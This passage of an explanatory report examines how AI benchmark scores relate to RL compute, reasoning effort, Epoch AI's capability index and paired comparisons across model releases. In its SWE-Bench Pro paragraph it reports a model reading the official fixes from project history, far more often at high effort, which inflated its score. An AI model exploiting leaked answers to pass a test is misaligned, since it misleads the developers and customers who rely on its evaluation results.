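Early gains from RL took little compute because developers had used so little RL before. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP on RL for R1, around 20 per cent of the compute for pretraining the base model. Khatri and colleagues put the share at 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero, a related model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1 per cent and still scored about as well as R1 and o1, partly because Nvidia first trained it on reasoning that R1 had written. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL compute a developer used.

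Epoch AI expected this phase, in which reinforcement learning (RL) could be scaled up with relatively little compute, to end soon. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would match the compute of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Developers might also run short of suitable problems to train on.

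Ord calculates that if RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps from scaling RL by 10 or 100 times, after which further gains would take far more compute. He estimated that matching a step such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 through RL alone would take about a million times as much RL compute.

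The million is a rough figure because it combines Ord's reading of the AIME charts with two older estimates of how thinking time trades off against training compute, one of them from board games. It also assumes recipes stay the same, although Khatri's team found large differences between them. The best score on Epoch AI's capability scale was still rising at a steady 14 points a year in mid-2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so any slowdown in RL has not yet reduced the overall pace.

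### How much a score depends on effort

Ord found that a hundredfold increase in thinking often raises a model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent on tests that need a lot of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved with more thinking at nearly the same rate as o1. Some models level off earlier, and today's flagships gain most from the first increases in effort.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a well-documented example. Artificial Analysis tested it at five effort settings, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on interactive games whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. One lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The dollar figures are the cost of each test run, rounded to the nearest thousand.

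| Effort | Intelligence Index | ARC-AGI-3, notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Xhigh | 55 | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 55 | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 52 | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 43 | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

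Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to max adds 14 points to its Intelligence Index score and increases the cost of an average task from $1.42 to $6.24. In early September, Artificial Analysis scored Astra 6 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at max. That comparison used an earlier version of the index, so the two gaps are not on quite the same scale. If the 6-point lead carried over to the current version, Sol at max would score about 51, roughly level with Astra at medium and well ahead of Astra at low.

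Extra thinking time can add very little at the highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 58 on low effort and 66 on max, which used 11 times as many output tokens. The last step, from xhigh to max, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

Changing a model's effort setting can reverse its ranking against another model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports Elo ratings, as used in chess, from a test of professional work. Claude Opus 5 scored 1720 at max effort, against 1574 for the older Fable 5. Under the usual Elo formula, it would win about 70 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. At medium effort it scored 1470 and would win only about 35 per cent. At high effort, Opus 5 still beat Fable 5 at less than half the cost, $10.41 a task against $22.30.

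Published rankings can obscure differences in reasoning effort. One of Epoch AI's tables gives GPT-5.1 a score of 150.25 at high effort and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.03 at xhigh. The 1.8-point gain combines a new model with a higher effort setting, and readers can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

In the ARC-AGI-3 results, the effect of the effort setting depended on the surrounding software. Effort made almost no difference to the score when the model's reasoning was preserved, but with notes only, max effort had the highest score and the lowest cost. Thinking more per step may lower the cost by reducing the number of steps, since the model processes the earlier conversation again at each one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with GPT-5.6 Luna. On tasks it solved at every setting, Luna needed 21.5 calls per task with reasoning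 off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

High reasoning effort can also inflate a score. SWE-Bench Pro asks models to fix faults in real software projects, and the original test files included each project's history, where a model could find the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at the xhigh setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent.

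### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks designed to make long reasoning fail. In one, the model reads that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two, but the question includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned at length about the probability version. Its reasoning returned to the irrelevant details after it had considered the simple answer. OpenAI's o3 had steadier accuracy. When models had to predict grades, longer thinking led them to rely more on plausible but misleading clues, though a few worked examples largely corrected this.

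In the most dramatic result, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 to 30 per cent with five distractions, but in that experiment the model chose how long to think. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra thinking caused the errors. When the researchers set the thinking budget, R1 showed no such drop. Opus 4 declined in both experiments, which is better evidence that extra thinking causes errors. Accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic tests, and it declined little with longer thinking on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, where larger models had done worse.

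Other researchers have since found similar declines. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six models at successive stages of their reasoning. On average, their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The loss was 1.8 points on maths problems and 17.0 on GPQA's science questions.

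The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the kind of question. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognised that a question had no determinate answer 77.1 per cent of the time when they answered directly, but 62.1 per cent of the time with the longest reasoning. On questions that did have an answer, accuracy stayed near 82 per cent. Sometimes thinking longer helps little or not at all. On a test of visual attention in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to xhigh multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold and lifted its accuracy from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. Claude Fable 5 gained nothing from 31 times the spending. These models could not pick out the right details in the image, so the extra reasoning was about the wrong ones.

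Evidence that the 2026 flagships really get worse at higher effort settings is weaker. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it failed eight tasks it had solved at high, and solved five it had failed. All eight models that Sun and colleagues tested failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. But the team ran each of these tasks only once per setting. When they examined four runs per task on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

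Sun and colleagues also tried starting every task at the lowest effort and raising it only after a failed check. This matched or beat the highest fixed effort setting for every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. Part of the advantage comes from the extra attempts, and the method requires a way to check the answer.

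## How often does the next flagship score higher overall?

The next release in a model line usually scores higher on Epoch AI's capability scale. Five lines (GPT, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Grok) had 44 successive releases up to August 2026, of which 38 scored higher than the release before and six scored lower. Measurement error could explain each of the six falls and 20 of the 38 rises.

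### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can rank both GPT-4 and GPT-6. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by linking tests through the models they have in common. If some models were run on tests A and B, and others on B and C, the results on B show how hard A is compared with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a method close to item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

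Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three together using only benchmark results, not release dates or compute.

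Two of its benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI gives the expected scores at 140 and 150, and the formula gives the rest:

| Model's ECI score | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
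| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

When a model's expected score is near 50 per cent, one more ECI point adds a quarter of the slope to that score, or about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 170, close to the best models of late 2026, one more point adds only about a tenth of a percentage point on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability can therefore raise the score noticeably on one test and barely change it on another.

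Individual scores vary around these curves. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists GPT-5 with an ECI score of 150 and a score of 66 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, slightly below the predicted 72. Grok 4 scored 67 per cent, although its ECI score is three points lower.

Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts some raw scores. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for faulty questions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43 per cent for the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. A raw score of 40 per cent on those tiers would count as about 70 per cent (40/57).

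Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that when the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete about half the time, timed by how long the task takes a skilled person. The match is loose, since GPT-5's time horizon is 3 hours 23 minutes and that of the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is 39 minutes, a fivefold difference for a gap of 5 points. In 2026, the best closed models led the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI compares with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

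The width of the 90 per cent interval depends on how many benchmarks a model has been tested on and how far it is from the two anchors. On 1 September 2026 the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.5 and 9.3 for the first GPT-4.

### The count, release by release

The table lists successive releases with their scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The last column shows whether each release's 90 per cent interval overlaps the previous release's.

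| Line | Release | ECI score (90% interval) | Change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | | |
| | GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.9 (116.0–124.2) | −4.3 | yes |
| | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 126.0 (120.9–127.4) | +4.1 | yes |
| | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | +1.6 | yes |
| | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | +1.2 | yes |
| | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 129.1 (124.1–130.7) | +0.3 | yes |
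| | GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.4 (125.0–131.2) | +0.3 | yes |
| | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | +8.3 | no |
| | GPT-4.1 | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) | −0.1 | yes |
| | GPT-5 | 150.0 (anchor) | +12.5 | no |
| | GPT-5.1 | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) | −0.4 | yes |
| | GPT-5.2 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | +3.7 | no |
| | GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | +3.2 | yes |
| | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | +2.2 | yes |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | +2.4 | yes |
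| Claude Opus | Claude 2 | 119.5 (113.4–123.8) | | |
| | Claude 2.1 | 118.3 (110.9–120.6) | −1.2 | yes |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | +8.2 | no |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 (140.9–144.5) | +16.5 | no |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 (142.3–146.2) | +1.4 | yes |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | +5.5 | no |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | +5.0 | no |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | +1.0 | yes |
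| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | +1.8 | yes |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | +3.9 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet | 119.8 (112.5–122.9) | | |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 (anchor) | +10.2 | no |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) | +4.3 | yes |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | +7.5 | no |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 (139.5–143.6) | +0.5 | yes |
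| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 (145.2–148.3) | +4.6 | no |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 (149.9–154.3) | +5.2 | no |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 155.9 (153.2–157.9) | +3.7 | yes |
| Gemini Pro | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 116.9 (110.6–119.7) | | |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 127.2 (122.6–129.4) | +10.2 | no |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 132.7 (128.5–133.8) | +5.5 | yes |
| | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 135.6 (132.1–137.3) | +2.9 | yes |
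| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | +9.0 | no |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 143.0 (139.6–145.8) | −1.6 | yes |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | +2.8 | yes |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | +7.2 | no |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | +1.6 | yes |
| Grok | Grok 2, December 2024 | 130.8 (125.8–131.9) | | |
| | Grok 3 | 139.1 (136.4–140.3) | +8.3 | no |
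| | Grok 4 | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) | +7.8 | no |
| | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 (149.3–154.1) | +5.2 | no |
| | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149.2 (147.8–150.6) | −2.9 | yes |
| | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) | +4.7 | no |
| | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | +2.3 | yes |

The count is this reference's own:

| Line | Steps | Up | Down | Intervals that don't overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 14 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
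| Claude Sonnet | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini Pro | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 44 | 38 | 6 | 18 |

The score rises in all 18 steps where the two models' intervals don't overlap. Excluding Sonnet, a middle tier with no falls, makes the record slightly worse, at 31 rises in 37 steps.

One model can be stronger than another even if their intervals overlap, as those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 do. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90 per cent interval spans about 3.3 standard errors, so the standard error is 1.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for GPT-5.5. If the two errors are also independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.9 points. A gap of 2.2 points would then mean about an 87 per cent chance that GPT-5.5 is the stronger model.

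Epoch AI can now directly calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra has a 99 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

The score rose in all ten steps to a new whole-number version, such as Grok 3 to Grok 4, with a median gain of 7.5 points. The smallest gain, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, was half a point. The other 34 steps were point releases and new snapshots. The score rose in 28 of these and fell in six, and the median change across all 34 was a gain of 2.6 points.

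Models released after the 1 September data continued the pattern. In mid-September Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, and put Claude Fable 5.1 one point above Fable 5. In November it scored Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above Astra, the previous record holder. These three steps bring the count to 41 rises in 47 steps.

The answer depends more on which models are grouped into one line than on the margins of error. The table leaves out OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, which were sold alongside the GPT line. A single line of all these models in order of release would include two clear drops. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 6.4 points below o1-preview, and GPT-4.5 scored 5.0 points below o1, with no overlap between the intervals in either pair. Someone who always moved to OpenAI's newest large model would have switched to a lower-scoring one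 twice in four months, although each line was improving.

### The six falls

Some of the falls are more convincing than others. The table below gives the estimated chance that each one is real, using the same rough method as for GPT-5.5. It also gives the change in an older version of the index, which Epoch AI fitted to models released up to December 2025.

| Release that scored lower | Change, September 2026 | Change, older fit | Rough chance that the fall is real |
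|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 87% |
| Claude 2.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | −2.9 | not yet released | 96% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 scored higher than their predecessors in the older fit, so those two falls are better described as ties.

Grok 4.3 Beta is the strongest case of a real drop in score. xAI recovered within three months, when Grok 4.5 scored 1.8 points above Grok 4.20. Google recovered even faster, when its June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the March version by 1.2 points. OpenAI took longer. On this scale, no GPT-4 model passed the March 2023 original until the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, thirteen months later. Researchers who gave the same questions to the two 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 also found that the later one did worse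 on some tasks.

### How fast the scores rise

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and gets a slope of 6 points a year. A second line, fitted to the record-setting models with reasoning, from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), has a slope of 14 points a year.

These are the slopes of records, which no single family has to match. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records on the steeper line, Google two and Anthropic one. Five of OpenAI's ten were dearer "pro" versions, which the count above leaves out, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5. The families' own rates can be worked out from the first and last scores of their recent models:

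| Line | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 5, July 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 5, June 2026 | 12 |
| GPT | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 12 |
| Gemini Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 11 |
| Grok | Grok 4, July 2025 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 8 |

Faster release schedules make each step smaller and harder to measure. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that no later model has led for even four months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI released a new flagship every 67 days on average. At 14 points a year, a model line gains about 2.6 points in that time, roughly the margin of error on one model's score. Many of the overlaps in the table therefore result from the short time between releases. We can't distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-5.5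 with much confidence, but its interval is well above that of GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier.

It is less certain when progress sped up than the two slopes suggest. Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025 found that the best score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It included models from before 2023. The later analysis leaves those out and sorts the rest into reasoning and non-reasoning models before fitting the lines, so it could not have found a break at any other point.

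There is also a dispute about whether the slopes mean anything. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 need not represent the same amount of intelligence. This is a good objection, and it weakens the claim that progress has more than doubled in speed. It doesn't affect the count of rises and falls, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models.

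### Scores that move after release

Epoch AI estimates all model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so a new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and the scores of other models that took it. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The table compares four versions of the index. The newest scores are whole numbers from Epoch AI's pages on individual models, including *GPT-5.2*, *Gemini 3 Pro*, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Grok 3*.

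| Model | Models to December 2025 | Mid-2026 | 1 September 2026 | After the November change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 138.7 | | 139.1 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 149.6 | 150.0 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.4 | 153.1 | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.8 | 153.3 | 155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 155.1 | 154.6 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 158.3 | 157.7 | 160 |

Refits have moved GPT-5.2 from two points behind Gemini 3 Pro to two points ahead, though neither model changed. The order within a family has been steadier. Refits changed the size of the gains, for example widening Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro from 1.6 points to about 3, but only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 switched between scoring above and below their predecessors.

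GPT-5.5's interval also changed. It ran from 156.4 to 165.9 in the mid-2026 version, and by September its upper end had dropped to 161.5. The intervals account for noise in the benchmark results under one method, but not for changes Epoch AI makes to the method.

Launch-week scores need the most caution because they rest on the fewest tests. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's first score for Claude Opus 5 as 159, less than a point above Opus 4.8's score in the mid-2026 version. By 1 September, Opus 5's score had risen to 161.6 and its lead to 3.9 points.

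### The same family on the same tests

A simpler check is to follow one family on a fixed set of questions, with no statistical model in between. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* and its pages on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 give results for four models that came out within about six months:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess Puzzles | 14% | 21% | 41% | 52% |
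| Mystery Game Puzzles | 22% | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems | 5% | 27% | 32% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 77% | 79% | 83% | |
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 46% | 47% | 52% | 53% |

Scores rose at all fourteen steps. On another game benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 13 per cent, down from 14 for Opus 4.5, but the next two models scored 19 and 29. On ECI, Opus 4.7 scored one point higher than Opus 4.6, the smallest gain in the series, but the raw score on the chess puzzles nearly doubled. Over the whole period, the raw score on hard mathematics rose elevenfold and the score on factual questions rose by a seventh.

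Gemini's Pro models improved on most of the same tests. From the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, scores rose from 41 to 75 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, from 5 to 31 on the second, and from 23 to 40 on GDPval, a test of professional work. OpenAI's gains were less even. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5 by ten points on FrontierMath's hardest tier and by five on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but both scored 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

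### What hides a gain or inflates it

Gains are hard to see once models score near the top of a test. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is improving faster than the evaluations used to measure it. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 22 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 10 per cent on the second ARC-AGI test. The best scores on them are now 100 and 96 per cent.

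A test can also be too hard to show a gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are more than seven points apart on the overall index, but both scored 1 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects. The best model now scores 41 per cent on that test.

Contamination raises scores when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, because the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Newer models have usually trained on more recent text, which has had more time to pick up leaked answers, so contamination tends to favour the later model in a comparison. The Italian site noze.it reports, from OpenAI's published figures, that GPT-6 Astra's score on one cybersecurity benchmark dropped from 100 to 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that drop may be because the new problems are harder, but the perfect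 score on the old version did not predict how well the model would do on new problems.

Some developers also train specifically for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their releases look better than they are.

Launch charts inflate gains because the developer picks the tests and the settings. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent in about 75 minutes. In the same results, Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of Sol on the broad Intelligence Index. OpenAI's headline figure for ARC-AGI-3 was the 99.9 per cent Astra scored with its reasoning preserved, rather than the 62.7 per cent it scored with notes only.

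Epoch AI accepts developers' own figures for some older benchmarks, knowing they may be cherry-picked. It also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. This protects the index better against selective reporting than against contamination.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Fable 5's safeguards stop it from answering some questions, which Anthropic can pass to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis allowed this fallback in its June 2026 tests, where it was used in about 8 per cent of tasks, and ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, found that the model ranked at or near the top wherever testers allowed the fallback, and dropped significantly where they counted a refusal as a failure or measured the two models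 separately. ARC Prize would not run its verified tests because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions. The size of the step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 therefore depends on how testers treat refusals. Both treatments are defensible, since the higher score reflects what a customer using the fallback gets and the lower one reflects what Fable 5 can do alone.

Lastly, testers revise their indices. A week after Fable 5 scored 64.9, Artificial Analysis was reporting results on a new version of its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra's 61.2 three months later therefore looks like a step back from Fable 5, although Epoch AI puts Astra three points ahead. After another revision in September, Artificial Analysis's page of 9 September showed Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 0.3, though the models themselves had not changed.

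These revisions are reasonable because an index has to drop saturated tests to stay useful. The new tests can favour different models, so buyers can expect the gap between two models to change with each version of the index.

Using a single number also means assuming that models differ mainly along one dimension. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions this and fits four separate skills instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Epoch AI's own pages contain plenty of examples of uneven performance. Opus 4.8 is four points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index, but nearly level with it on chess puzzles (52 per cent against 51) and well behind on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified (53 per cent against 74).

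## On which tasks do newer flagships do worse, and why?

Newer flagships have done worse than their predecessors at following exact formatting instructions, at some hard mathematics, and at office work in which one unnecessary action counts as a failure. The most detailed evidence concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 2.4 points above GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's overall scale but below it on parts of two careful comparisons.

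### How a paired comparison works

In a paired comparison, testers run the old and new models several times on each task, with the same settings, and compare the results task by task.

Testing both models on the same tasks removes a large source of noise. Suppose two models each succeed on about 64 per cent of tasks, and a tester runs each model once on a different set of 711 tasks. The gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, partly because one set may be harder, so a real fall of 4 points could easily be mistaken for chance. When both models do the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap.

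Testers need repeated runs to tell real changes from luck. If an upgrade leaves a model's success rate on a question at 70 per cent, a tester who asks once before and once after will see the answer go from right to wrong in 21 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.3). With 50 answers from each model, the tester can estimate each success rate with a standard error of 6 or 7 points and see whether they differ.

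A paired comparison also reveals the losses that an average hides behind gains on other tasks.

### Fifty answers to each of 900 questions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public benchmark questions between 30 July and 13 August 2026. They used 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether an answer obeys precise instructions. Each model answered every question 50 times at medium reasoning effort, for a total of 135,000 answers.

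A question counted as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points, for example from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 35 or fewer, and a statistical test, corrected for the large number of questions, showed that the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Xu and Wu checked this rule by shuffling the two models' answers to each question 1,000 times and applying it again. In at least 95 per cent of the shuffles, it found no changed questions.

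| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instruction following | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instruction following | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
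| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instruction following | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both gains and losses. In the six where the average rose, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4 and 8.3 per cent of the questions. A customer who approved the upgrade based only on the average would have missed these losses.

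The change in score also depends on which model a customer upgrades from. On olympiad mathematics, customers who moved from GPT-5.4 straight to Sol gained 3.2 points, while those who moved from GPT-5.5 lost 4.1. The test has only 100 problems, so each difference comes from changed results on a small number of them.

Xu and Wu also checked what a tester would have learned from one answer per model. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions went from a right answer to a wrong one. The full set of 50 answers showed a reliable decline on only 87 of these questions, and a reliable improvement on eight. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 questions that had reliably got worse.

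Most of the loss in instruction following came from formatting. IFBench's official grading program scores each answer twice, once as written (strict) and once after stripping some surface formatting (loose). Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell 3.9 points, from 64.6 to 60.7 per cent, but the loose score fell only 0.04 points, to about 69.8 per cent. Out of 15,000 answers, the number that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that failed both checks barely changed (4,528 and 4,534). A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program that expects a fixed format would break more often.

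The share of changed questions would probably be lower on an ordinary test, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. They rejected GPQA Diamond because only 8 of 30 sampled questions met that condition. The result does not depend much on the 20-point threshold, since every comparison still had both gains and losses at any threshold from 10 to 25 points. It is also not limited to OpenAI's models. An earlier study of small Llama and Qwen models, which Xu and Wu cite, found reliable changes on 21 to 28 per cent of questions, compared with 12 to 24 per cent in Xu and Wu's study.

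### Office workflows with one action too many

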